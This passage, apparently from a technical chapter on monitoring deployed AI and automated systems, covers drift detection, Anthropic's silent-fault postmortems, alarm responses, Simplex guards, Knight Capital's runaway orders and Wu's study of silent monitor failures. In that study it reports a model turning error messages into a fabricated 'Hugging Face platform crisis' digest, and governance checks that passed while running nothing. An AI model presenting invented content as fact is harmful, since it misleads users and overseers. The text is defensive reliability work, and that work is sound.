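In a staged release, engineers first send a small share of real requests to a new version, often called a canary, and compare it with the old version. Both versions run at the same time on the same mix of requests, so a change in the requests, such as a new supplier template, should affect both equally. Any difference between them was therefore probably caused by the new version.

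A small canary limits the damage but takes longer to detect a problem. If the new version raises the error rate from 1.0% to 1.5%, the company needs about 6,100 labelled invoices from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A canary that handles 1% of the traffic receives 100 invoices a day, so the test would take two months. In that time, the canary would cause about 30 extra errors, compared with about 3,000 if every invoice had gone to the new version. With 10% of the traffic, the test would take six days.

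A canary can miss faults that appear only under full load or after long use, so engineers often add a soak period, a minimum time a version must run before they release it more widely.

### Comparing distributions

Without labels, software can still compare the distribution of recent inputs or outputs with an earlier one. The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure. It sorts values into groups and compares the share in each group now (p) with the earlier share (q):

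PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Suppose the résumé tool described at the beginning had classed 10% of applicants as experienced in an earlier intake and 60% in the new one. The experienced group contributes 0.5 × ln(6) to the PSI and the remaining applicants contribute −0.5 × ln(0.44). The total is about 1.3, which is above a common alarm threshold of 0.2.

Small batches can exceed that threshold by chance. With ten groups and 50 values, random variation alone gives a PSI of about 0.18. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and no drift. With 50 records a day, the PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it did so on 12 days, and with 200 on fewer than two.

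Monitoring many features adds false alarms too. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to 14 independent features, will flag at least one on about half of all days. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of features, which makes small shifts harder to detect. The detailed counts in Singh's study are identical with and without the correction, so they don't support Singh's conclusion that it substantially reduced false alarms.

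### Shifts without errors, and errors without shifts

A distribution can shift without an increase in errors. If the company opens a Spanish branch, the share of invoices in Spanish will jump, but the model may read them as accurately as the others. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, calls this virtual drift, in contrast to real drift, which reduces accuracy.

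Errors can also rise while the distributions of inputs and outputs stay the same. Suppose the model assigns each invoice to a department, and the company moves the cleaning budget from one department to another. The invoices look the same and the model gives the same answers as before, but its answers for cleaning invoices are now wrong. This is an example of concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Errors can also cancel out in the totals, for example if the model starts assigning as many of department A's invoices to department B as it assigns of B's to A.

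No monitor can detect pure concept drift from inputs and outputs alone, because neither changes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this on loan data. The researchers made the same changes to applicants' details in two versions of the data, but in one version they also reversed 2–20% of the true outcomes. Every label-free measure was the same in both versions.

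In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) studied a model that uses a survey of technology workers to predict whether a person has sought mental-health treatment. In simulated data, they gradually weakened the link between treatment and how much a mental-health condition interferes with work. Precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that were right, fell from 78% to below 70%. Two of three kinds of monitor gave no useful warning. The third raised alarms at 14 of 21 steps, including two before precision had clearly begun to fall, so an operator could not have relied on it. The researchers designed the change to leave the inputs unchanged, so the experiment shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

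### How well drift alarms track lost accuracy

Recent evidence suggests that drift alarms are a poor guide to accuracy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the correlation between feature drift and performance loss as weak. Of the sources reviewed in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), many monitor inputs or predictions for drift, but only two monitor concept drift.

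*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) studies AI models that estimate how a radio signal changes on its way to the receiver. Its drift detector runs on an estimate of the models' error instead of on their inputs.

Radio transmissions include pilots, signals that the receiver knows in advance. The researchers hid some pilots from the model, measured how well it reconstructed them, and ran CUSUM on those measurements. False alarms stayed within the target in 113 of 135 simulated cases, and in 128 after the researchers adjusted the threshold for extreme values.

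Even that estimate could be misleading, because a lower average error in the signal estimate did not mean that the receiver could decode more data. In one test, 33–39% of data blocks failed when the system used it to switch between the AI model and a conventional method, compared with 16–17% for the conventional method alone.

Other studies test whether accurate alarms help a system that retrains its model after each one. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) found a significant correlation between the number of correct alarms and the model's error in 14 of 29 setups, and in 12 of those 14, more correct alarms went with more errors. Komorniczak cites an earlier study in which retraining on a fixed schedule gave better accuracy than any of the drift detectors tested. Accurate alarms therefore don't guarantee a good model, so a good model is weak evidence that its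 drift detector works.

A drift alarm gives the invoice company a reason to label a sample from the affected group, but the company shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that the error rate is steady.

### Proxy signals and late labels

Users often react to bad outputs by retrying, correcting, interrupting or complaining, and software can count these reactions. In the invoice system, the company could count returned payments and records that clerks edit.

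For *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), the Claude Code user benvanik had Claude analyse 6,852 of his own session files. Between early February and late March 2026, his interruptions of the agent rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls. The agent also read less before editing, with file reads per edit falling from 6.6 to 2.0. He linked the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users.

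A member of the Claude Code team, bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display and didn't reduce the reasoning. The user had also begun running many more agents at once, which could have changed both measures. His data are good evidence that his sessions changed, but they can't establish the cause.

Reports are more useful if engineers can trace them to specific requests. In another exchange, a user supplied feedback IDs for five conversations, and bcherny read those conversations. He found that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, and that the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

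Complaints may also have no single cause. After users reported that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had gotten worse, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team had found several smaller problems but no conclusive large one.

True labels sometimes arrive on their own, but late. For example, the invoice company may learn of an overpayment only when a supplier reconciles its accounts. Lafrance and colleagues simulated an alarm that goes off when precision drops by more than five percentage points. It went off after about ten days with immediate labels and after about 17 days with labels a week late. With labels a month late, it never went off during the simulated month.

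The first labels to arrive can also be misleading. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, warns that a low error based on incomplete sales records can create false confidence. Similarly, suppliers probably complain about underpayments sooner than they return overpayments. The company should wait until most of a month's labels have arrived before comparing that month with earlier ones.

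### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Visible errors can lead to a quick repair. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a rise in failed requests at 10:34 UTC on 27 November 2026 and a deployed fix at 10:40 (*Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). But it needed weeks to find three silent faults in August and September 2025, which it describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

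| Fault | Start | Share of requests affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Not published | 2 September |
| Faulty choice of tokens | 25 August | Not published | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server, while other users noticed nothing.

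The second fault was a configuration mistake on servers with Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault came from software that translates the model's code for the same chips. A fast method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. A workaround from December 2024 hid the bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next.

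Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. The routing fault ran for 30 days before the first fix. By 16 September, the fix had reached Anthropic's own platform and Google Cloud, but it was still incomplete on Amazon's platform.

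Anthropic's existing benchmarks, spot checks and canary releases to small groups missed the faults, and it gives several reasons. The evaluations were noisy and did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The three faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to one cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load change.

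The fault was probably also harder to detect because it affected only a small share of requests. Suppose a model normally fails 10% of test questions but fails 20% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to those servers, the overall failure rate rises only to 10.08%, and detecting the change would take about 870,000 questions. If 16% go there, the rate rises to 11.6%, and about 2,300 questions would be enough. Engineers who tested the wrong servers separately would need only about 70. Engineers can therefore detect some faults more easily by checking results separately for each server type, model and platform.

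User reports helped engineers isolate the faults, and reports about Opus 3 led them to undo the third change on that model too. Anthropic then developed evaluations that more reliably tell working versions from broken ones, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters in outputs, switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, and planned better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

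### The Claude Code problems of 2026

The same weakness recurred seven months later. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three more overlapping changes in the software around the model. Direct access to the model through the API was unaffected.

- On 4 March, Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium, to shorten long waits. After complaints, Anthropic reversed this on 7 April.
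- On 26 March, an update was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had taken earlier steps. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, a new instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It made the agent worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

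Users complained about Claude Code's quality for six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). As in 2025, Anthropic at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems.

The three changes reached users for different reasons. The first was mainly a misjudgement of what users wanted, since evaluations had shown slightly lower performance at medium effort. The deletion bug went unnoticed in code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. The word limit passed several weeks of testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test.

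Continuous evaluations of the API alone would have missed all three faults, because they were in Claude Code. Test questions have to go through the same product and settings as a customer's request. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's built-in instructions, and to put any change that might make the agent less capable through a soak period and a gradual release.

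## What the system does after an alarm

When a check flags an output, the harness has to respond, often within seconds and with nobody watching. The invoice system has six options.

| Response | When it fits | In the invoice system | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | A delay does less harm than an error | Leave the invoice unpaid for now | Coverage falls |
| Retry | The fault will probably pass | Send the file again after a lost connection | Can repeat an action |
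| Switch to a fallback | A simpler method can do most of the job | Pay the amount on the purchase order | Handles fewer cases |
| Stop all similar actions | Several alarms seem to share a cause | Pause payments to one supplier | Delays correct payments too |
| Undo | The action has already happened | Ask the supplier to return €1,470 | May fail or come too late |
| Send the case to a person | It needs judgement and can wait | Put the invoice in a clerk's queue | Slow and expensive |

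Withholding the payment first usually makes sense, because the harness can then still retry, use a fallback or call a clerk. The harness also needs a default in case all of these fail. Without one, an invoice could stay unpaid indefinitely, since blocked agents often don't find a permitted route by themselves, as the verifier experiments showed.

### Retries and repeated payments

A retry helps if the fault is gone by the second attempt. If a connection drops 5% of requests at random, one retry cuts the failures to 0.25%. But if the model always mistakes the account balance for the total, every retry will return the same wrong figure, €2,910.

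Retrying until a check passes can also let errors through. Suppose the model returns a different wrong amount each time and the check misses 10% of wrong amounts. After five attempts, the chance that at least one wrong amount has passed is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The harness should therefore limit the number of attempts. Automatic repairs carry a similar risk, since SilentGuard's repair version marked some wrong counts as verified.

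A retried action can do more damage than a retried question:

1. The harness asks the bank to pay a supplier €1,440.
2. The bank transfers the money.
3. The connection drops before the confirmation arrives.
4. The harness can't distinguish this from a request that never reached the bank, so it sends the request again.
5. The bank pays another €1,440.

An idempotency key prevents a retry from making the same payment twice. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The harness creates a unique label for the payment, which serves as the key, and saves it before the first attempt. It sends the same label with every attempt. The bank stores each label with the result, and if a label arrives again, it returns the earlier confirmation without moving any more money.

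The key has to identify the intended payment, not the attempt, because if the agent restarts and creates a new key for the same invoice, the bank will pay twice. Building the key from the supplier's name and the invoice number avoids that. No key would have stopped the €2,910 payment, though, because that request was wrong the first time the agent sent it.

Once the money has gone, the company can try a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets the effect of an earlier one. It could ask the supplier to return €1,470 or deduct that amount from the next bill. For a task with several steps, the harness can record an offsetting action for each step and run those actions in reverse order if a later step fails.

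A compensating action doesn't return everything to its earlier state. The supplier may have gone bankrupt in the meantime, and a customer who has read an email will still know what it said. If the alarm was false, the compensating action is itself an error. Compensating actions therefore need their own checks and idempotency keys.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker in software stops all actions of one kind after repeated failures. While it is "closed", requests pass through. After a set number of failures, it "opens" and rejects every request. After a waiting period, it lets one test request through and closes again if the test succeeds.

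The invoice company could give each supplier its own breaker, which opens after three flagged invoices in a row. Payments to other suppliers would continue. If the check normally flags 2.5% of invoices and the flags are independent, the chance that any given three invoices in a row are all flagged is 1 in 64,000, so three flags in a row are good evidence of a common cause, such as a new template. For the test request, the harness could reread one of the held invoices and compare the result with the supplier's statement, without paying anything.

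### The Simplex design

A fallback is only useful if it takes over in time. Control engineers have studied this problem since the 1990s under the name Simplex. A Simplex system has three parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody has fully verified;
- a simple safety controller that engineers have verified;
- a decision module that switches from the first to the second when necessary.

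*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, in which the safety controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. The "complex controller" in such a design can be a human pilot.

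Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards an obstacle. Its brakes reduce its speed by 5 m/s every second, and they start to act 0.5 seconds after the switch. For speed v, delay t and braking a, the distance it needs is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and 400 / 10 = 40 m while braking, so the switch must act at least 50 m from the obstacle. If it acts at 45 m, only 35 m remain when the brakes engage, and the car hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 35), or about 7 m/s.

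At 45 m the car hasn't hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. A state is recoverable if the safety controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. The decision module has to switch to that controller while the state is still recoverable, and *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes adding a margin for how far the system can move between two checks. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel 2 m between checks, so the switching distance becomes 52 m. This distance also depends on the road, and if rain halves the braking force, the car needs 90 m plus the margin.

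Switching back too early can make the system alternate rapidly between controllers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum waiting time so that the safety controller can stabilise the vehicle before the system switches back. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller.

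### The last safe moment for a payment

If the company can't recall a payment, the harness can only stop it before sending it to the bank. The company can allow time to cancel payments by scheduling them for later instead of sending them for immediate execution. If the bank executes them at 17:00 and needs ten minutes to cancel one, the harness has until 16:50 to act on an alarm.

For a stream of payments, the company can set a limit on the total. Suppose it pays 10,000 invoices averaging €1,500 over a ten-hour day, or €25,000 a minute, and stopping the stream takes two minutes. If a fault makes every payment wrong, another €50,000 will leave after the alarm. To keep the loss below €200,000, the switch must act when payments that match no bill reach €150,000:

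stopping point = largest acceptable loss − payment rate × delay

Paying more slowly has the same effect as driving more slowly, since less money leaves during the delay.

### The aviation standard

ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, has turned the Simplex idea into an aircraft standard, F3269. It covers functions that manufacturers can't certify in the usual way, such as an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. According to the standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), run-time assurance is an alternative to proving such a function safe during design.

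Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe the draft of the current edition in *ASTM F3269*. In that draft, an input manager validates incoming data, and a safety monitor watches the aircraft, the complex function or both. If the monitor detects misbehaviour, it commands a switch to pass control to a recovery function. These parts must meet the same level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed.

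The coverage rule may be the most useful part for other fields. At every operating point, the aircraft needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must build it or forbid operation at that point. Under the same rule, an invoice agent whose harness could check payments but not refunds would not be allowed to issue refunds.

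The recovery can be drastic. If an experimental German cargo drone leaves its permitted area, the system ends the flight to keep the aircraft from reaching a populated area. A person can also serve as the recovery function. Manufacturers can update the complex function more easily after certification, because the safety case depends on the parts around it. A company could likewise replace its language model and keep its payment gate, though it would have to confirm that the gate still covers everything the new model can do.

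### The case for a simple guard

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain why testing can't replace such a guard in critical systems. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of running another n hours without failing. The target for commercial aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which would take about 115,000 years to show by testing alone.

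Engineers of conventional software fill this gap by understanding in detail how the program works, but nobody understands large neural networks that well. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and adding a guard that is simple enough to verify. Engineers can then justify a strong claim about the whole system even if the AI is unreliable.

Like the monitors on tool calls, the guard needs accurate facts. A drone's guard can use a conventional navigation system to check whether the drone has left its permitted area. But a guard for a self-driving car may rely on the same AI-built picture of the road as the controller it checks, and if the AI has missed a pedestrian, the guard will allow the car to continue. A guard with its own simple sensors avoids this problem, but it tends to respond crudely, for example by braking hard in an emergency stop.

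Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several layers of protection, as nuclear power stations do. There, a limitation system first tries to keep the reactor within a safe range, and a separate shutdown system takes over if that fails. Even an imperfect limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rarer. The layers can still fail together, as separately written programs can.

### FAME and the unseen pedestrians

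Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor of this kind on a program that detects pedestrians in camera images. Their framework, FAME, converts safety requirements into formal rules about how signals may change over time and generates a small monitor from each rule. Under the main rule, while a pedestrian was within 30 m in front of the car, the detector's confidence had to exceed 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

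In 100 simulated drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke this requirement 31 times without any error signal. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one that it caught, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking had disappeared. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives and used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

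With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 79% and 99%. Yang and Wang also counted only violations of the requirement the monitor enforces as failures, so the figure doesn't cover other kinds of error. In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a rule against this, but checking it requires knowing whether the object is really a pedestrian. A car on the road would need a second source for that information, which the simulator already has.

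FAME allows three responses to an alarm. The car can make a controlled stop ("fail-safe"), switch to a backup component ("fail-operational"), or slow down and alert the driver ("fail-degraded"). The experiment measured only detection, not whether any of these responses would have worked in time. With the brakes and delay from the earlier example, a car travelling faster than 15 m/s (54 km/h) could not stop in time if the alarm came when a pedestrian was 30 m away.

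### Knight Capital's repeated orders

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because its software kept repeating orders. No AI was involved, but the failure closely resembles that of an agent that retries a payment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault to a software update that a technician copied to only seven of eight servers.

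On the eighth server, the new orders activated old code that split each customer's order into smaller ones. This code had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005. Another part of the system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the program sending the smaller orders. The server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

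Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected trades its systems couldn't match to an order, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they built up evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit within the first second. At that rate, an automatic stop after ten seconds would have left Knight with about $25 million in positions.

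Staff tried to repair the system by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but this made things worse by activating the old code there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market. If staff had disconnected first, they could have looked for the cause without losing about $10 million a minute.

### Limits on orders and trading halts

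Knight was already subject to a rule against such errors, the market access rule (15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in 2010 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. These brokers' systems must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The SEC found that Knight's controls didn't meet these requirements.

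Citigroup had only some of these limits in place in May 2022, when a trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the order and let $189 billion through to a trading program. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

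The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, explains the gap. Traders could override the system's "soft" blocks but not its "hard" ones. The order set off 711 alerts, 65 of them hard, in a window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader could dismiss the soft alerts without reading them all. The system had no hard block on an order's total value, although Citigroup's New York desk had one.

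The program was also spreading the sales over the rest of the day, so it had sold less than 1% of what it had received when the trader cancelled the order after about 15 minutes. The slow pace gave the trader time to recover from an error that the limits had only partly stopped.

Some brokers still set such limits badly. *Market Access Rule*, from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, FINRA, lists firms that chose unreasonable thresholds or exempted certain types of order. Even a well-chosen limit restricts only the size of an error. An order of ordinary size for the wrong company's shares will pass, just as the €2,910 payment passed a €10,000 gate.

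Exchanges also have circuit breakers for the whole market. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide on the SEC's website for investors, gives the US thresholds, which are based on how far the S&P 500 share index has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Response |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

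The first of these halts took effect on 9 March 2020, when the market fell 7% at the opening. In ThinkAdvisor's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* (2020), the president of the New York Stock Exchange says the purpose is to give investors time to understand what is happening. A halt doesn't reverse bad trades or keep prices from falling further. It would also be a poor defence against an error like Knight's, because Knight bought some shares and sold others, and the effects on an index could largely cancel out. Limits on individual shares are better suited to such errors, but a firm can still lose a great deal before a price moves far enough to trigger them.

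### Fail-open or fail-closed

The company also has to decide in advance what happens when a check itself breaks. Let w be the probability that an output is wrong and that the working check would have caught it. Let M be the cost of such an error and D the cost of delaying one output. The system should fail closed if

w × M > D

The check in the earlier example caught 90 errors in 10,000 invoices, so w is 0.9%. Suppose a delay costs €1 per invoice and an error costs the full amount of the bill. Paying without the check then has an expected cost of €0.36 for a €40 bill and €450 for a €50,000 one. The break-even amount is about €111, so the company should pay bills below that and hold larger ones until the check works again.

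D usually grows with time. Holding a bill for an hour costs almost nothing if it is due next week, but holding it past the due date may bring a late fee. The company could therefore fail closed at first and release the smaller payments as their due dates approach. The formula assumes that the check breaks by accident. If a fraudster can crash the check, for instance with a malformed file, w for that file may be close to 100%, and the system should hold the payment whatever the amount.

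For some systems, stopping is dangerous too. Yang and Wang warn that a false alarm could make a car brake suddenly on a clear motorway, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. Engineers therefore need a third option besides failing open or failing closed, a fallback that keeps the system moving safely.

| When the check breaks | Cost of stopping | Cost of proceeding | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
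| €40 bill | A late payment | At most €40 | Proceed |
| €50,000 bill | A late payment | Up to €50,000 | Stop |
| Broker's order system | Missed trades | Up to millions of dollars a minute | Stop |
| Car on a motorway | Possible rear-end collision | Possible undetected obstacle | Slow down and leave the road |

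## How the monitors themselves fail

The choice between failing open and failing closed applies only when the system detects that a check has broken. If a check breaks by passing everything, the harness keeps paying invoices and every indicator stays green. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures that went unreported for hours or weeks in a heavily monitored agent system.

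### Eight weeks in one agent system

The system is a personal assistant that has run on one Mac since March 2026. It has roughly 40 scheduled jobs, and in several of them language models summarise notes and articles and send the user a digest. By the end of the study it had 4,286 unit tests, which automatically test individual pieces of code, and 827 "governance" checks of whether the system followed its operator's rules.

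Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, 22 incidents met the study's conditions: the fault reached the live system, the automatic indicators stayed green for some time, and the operators later wrote a full analysis of the cause. The faults went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu sorted the incidents into five classes by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
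| Unexpected behaviour of the computer or operating system | 1 | macOS lacked a command that a safety script needed, so the script reported every tool as unavailable |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | Software looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| Error lost or stripped of its cause | 5 | A model provider's used-up quota reached the operator only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
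| Error turned into false content by a model or script | 4 | A digest announced a software release that had never happened |
| Missed operating step, or a diagnostic tool that could not see | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The failures that went unnoticed longest came from gaps between simple components, such as differences between the list of jobs and the actual schedule, which no test covered. A person checking the output was the first to notice about 70% of the failures, for example because a digest "looked shallow" or had not arrived. Tests necessarily found almost none, because the sample included only silent incidents and a fault caught by a test never became one.

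The study covers one system with one human operator, whom Wu describes as possibly more attentive than most. That operator and Claude, the AI model that helped build the system and write the paper, classified the incidents without an independent annotator. The study also omits failures that nobody had yet noticed, so the longest may have gone undetected for well over 60 days. It shows in detail how monitors fail, but its percentages may not apply to other systems.

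### An error message that became an industry analysis

One of the assistant's nightly jobs has a model extract points of interest from about 290 notes in batches. It then has a model look for common themes in the results. One night it went wrong as follows:

1. Text copied from the web contained a malformed character.
2. The software crashed on that character while writing a request to the model, which left the request incomplete.
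3. The receiving program rejected the request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. A logging function wrote this message to the channel that the next step used for data, so the job stored it as if it were a result from the notes.
5. The second model call received a collection of error messages and an instruction to find themes in them. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models.
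6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

No such crisis existed. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" because the system turns an internal error into believable text. A source check might well have passed the digest, since the error messages were in the model's input. An input check could have caught the fault by rejecting HTTP error codes where there should have been notes.

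The most important repair was a single redirection operator in the script, which sent diagnostic messages to a separate error channel and kept them out of the data. If only the malformed character had been removed, messages from any later error could still have entered the data.

### Checks that ran no code

The governance checks were short pieces of code in a settings file. A program read the code of each check from a field in that file and ran it. For 67 checks, somebody had put the code in a field with a different name:

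1. The program looked in the usual field and found nothing.
2. It passed an empty piece of text to the command that runs code.
3. Running no code caused no error.
4. The program recorded a pass.

The operators discovered this after months, when they added a new check, deliberately broke the rule it was meant to enforce, and found that the check still passed. The 67 checks were about 8% of the 827.

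The same system also hid broken checks. Its summary counted checks with the status "fail" but not those with the status "error", so it left out any check that crashed. The daily report then stated that all invariants held.

A check can also run without testing anything. Suppose the invoice company checks that every payment in the day's list is under €10,000. If a software update renames the list, the check may read an empty one and pass, because an empty list contains no payment of €10,000 or more.

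*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), a follow-up study of the same system, reports several more checks of this kind. One was meant to detect tampering with a log but returned "ok" when the whole log had been deleted. Another scored two performance figures as acceptable although nobody had measured them. A weekly health test passed for three months while testing the last backup model instead of the main one.

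### What checks written from past failures can catch

The operators also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see what their governance checks could have prevented. The checks that existed beforehand would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. The operators judged that the checks added afterwards would block at least half of failures of the same class for 13 of the 15 incidents.

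The zero is not very surprising, because the review included only incidents that the existing checks had missed. It can't show how many other faults those checks prevented. In 12 of the 15 cases, nobody had thought of that kind of problem, so no check covered it, and running the existing checks more often would not have helped.

The 87% figure is mostly a judgement about future repeats, though the operators partly tested it by deliberately reproducing ten known incidents and six suspected weaknesses. The checks caught all 16, but only after a first attempt exposed gaps and the operators filled them.

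A check written after a failure therefore protects mainly against the same failure happening again, and only if it covers more than the place where the failure first occurred. In one case, the operators added a missing line of code to one script. Two days later, an automatic editing tool introduced the same mistake into eight other scripts. Wu reports no recurrence of any fault for which the operators had written a scan of the whole code base.

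The follow-up study tested how well a monitor based on past failures catches new ones. The monitor is an automated reader that checks the assistant's digests for false content. Five fixed rules, each based on a past incident, flag suspicious text, and a language model then judges the flagged text. Tested without the language model, the rules caught all six examples of known faults and raised no false alarms on four good texts. They caught none of four new kinds of fault, such as an invented conference acceptance. Of the 24 past incidents Wu labelled, 16 left no false text for such a reader to find.

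The reader raised no alarms in 12 days of live use or in 56 later daily runs. Wu declined to report a precision figure because there were no alarms to judge. The digests may have contained no faults, or they may have contained faults that the reader could not detect. In 2025, Anthropic's evaluations also gave no warning, although its serving system had faults.

### Planting a fault

An operator can find out whether a silent check still works by giving it an error to catch. In the invoice system, a test of the addition check could go like this:

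1. Copy an old invoice and its verified record, and change the total in the copy from €1,440 to €2,910.
2. Mark the copy as a test in a field that the check doesn't read, and make sure that no payment can leave the company.
3. Send the record through the live harness with the same settings as real invoices.
4. Confirm that the check flags it and that the alarm reaches whoever should respond.
5. On a separate copy of the harness, switch the check off and send the record again. If an alarm still goes off, a different check caught the error, and the test has shown nothing about this one.
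6. Remove the test record. Repeat the test on a schedule and after every change to the check, the schema or the harness.

Step 4 has to cover the whole route to the response. When the automated reader first went live, its reports labeled its verdicts as affecting the system's quality scores. But the software added the verdicts after it had prepared the scoring request, so they could not affect the scores.

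The planted fault also has to resemble a real one. The assistant had an alert that was meant to detect a complete loss of its language models by searching a log for a certain phrase. The program that wrote the log had never used that phrase, but the alert passed its test because the test supplied the phrase.

Planted faults can contaminate real records if operators don't keep them separate. Tests of the automated reader wrote invented failures into its live history roughly three times a day for about two months.

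One planted fault is enough to expose a check that runs no code, but estimating how often a working check misses errors takes many more. If a check catches 30 out of 30 planted faults, its true miss rate for faults of that kind could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. The result doesn't apply to kinds of fault that nobody planted.

### Heartbeats

A monitor that has crashed raises no alarms, which looks the same as a quiet day. One of the assistant's monitoring scripts crashed on invalid text and stayed down for seven days, because nothing was checking that it ran. The operators then added a heartbeat, a regular signal that a program is still working. The invoice company could set one up as follows:

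1. At the end of each complete run, the monitor writes the time and the number of invoices it examined to a file.
2. A separate program on another machine reads the file every few minutes.
3. If the time is more than two runs old, that program raises an alarm.
4. It also raises an alarm if the number examined is well below the number of invoices the harness processed.
5. Every so often, an engineer stops the monitor on purpose to confirm that the alarm goes off.

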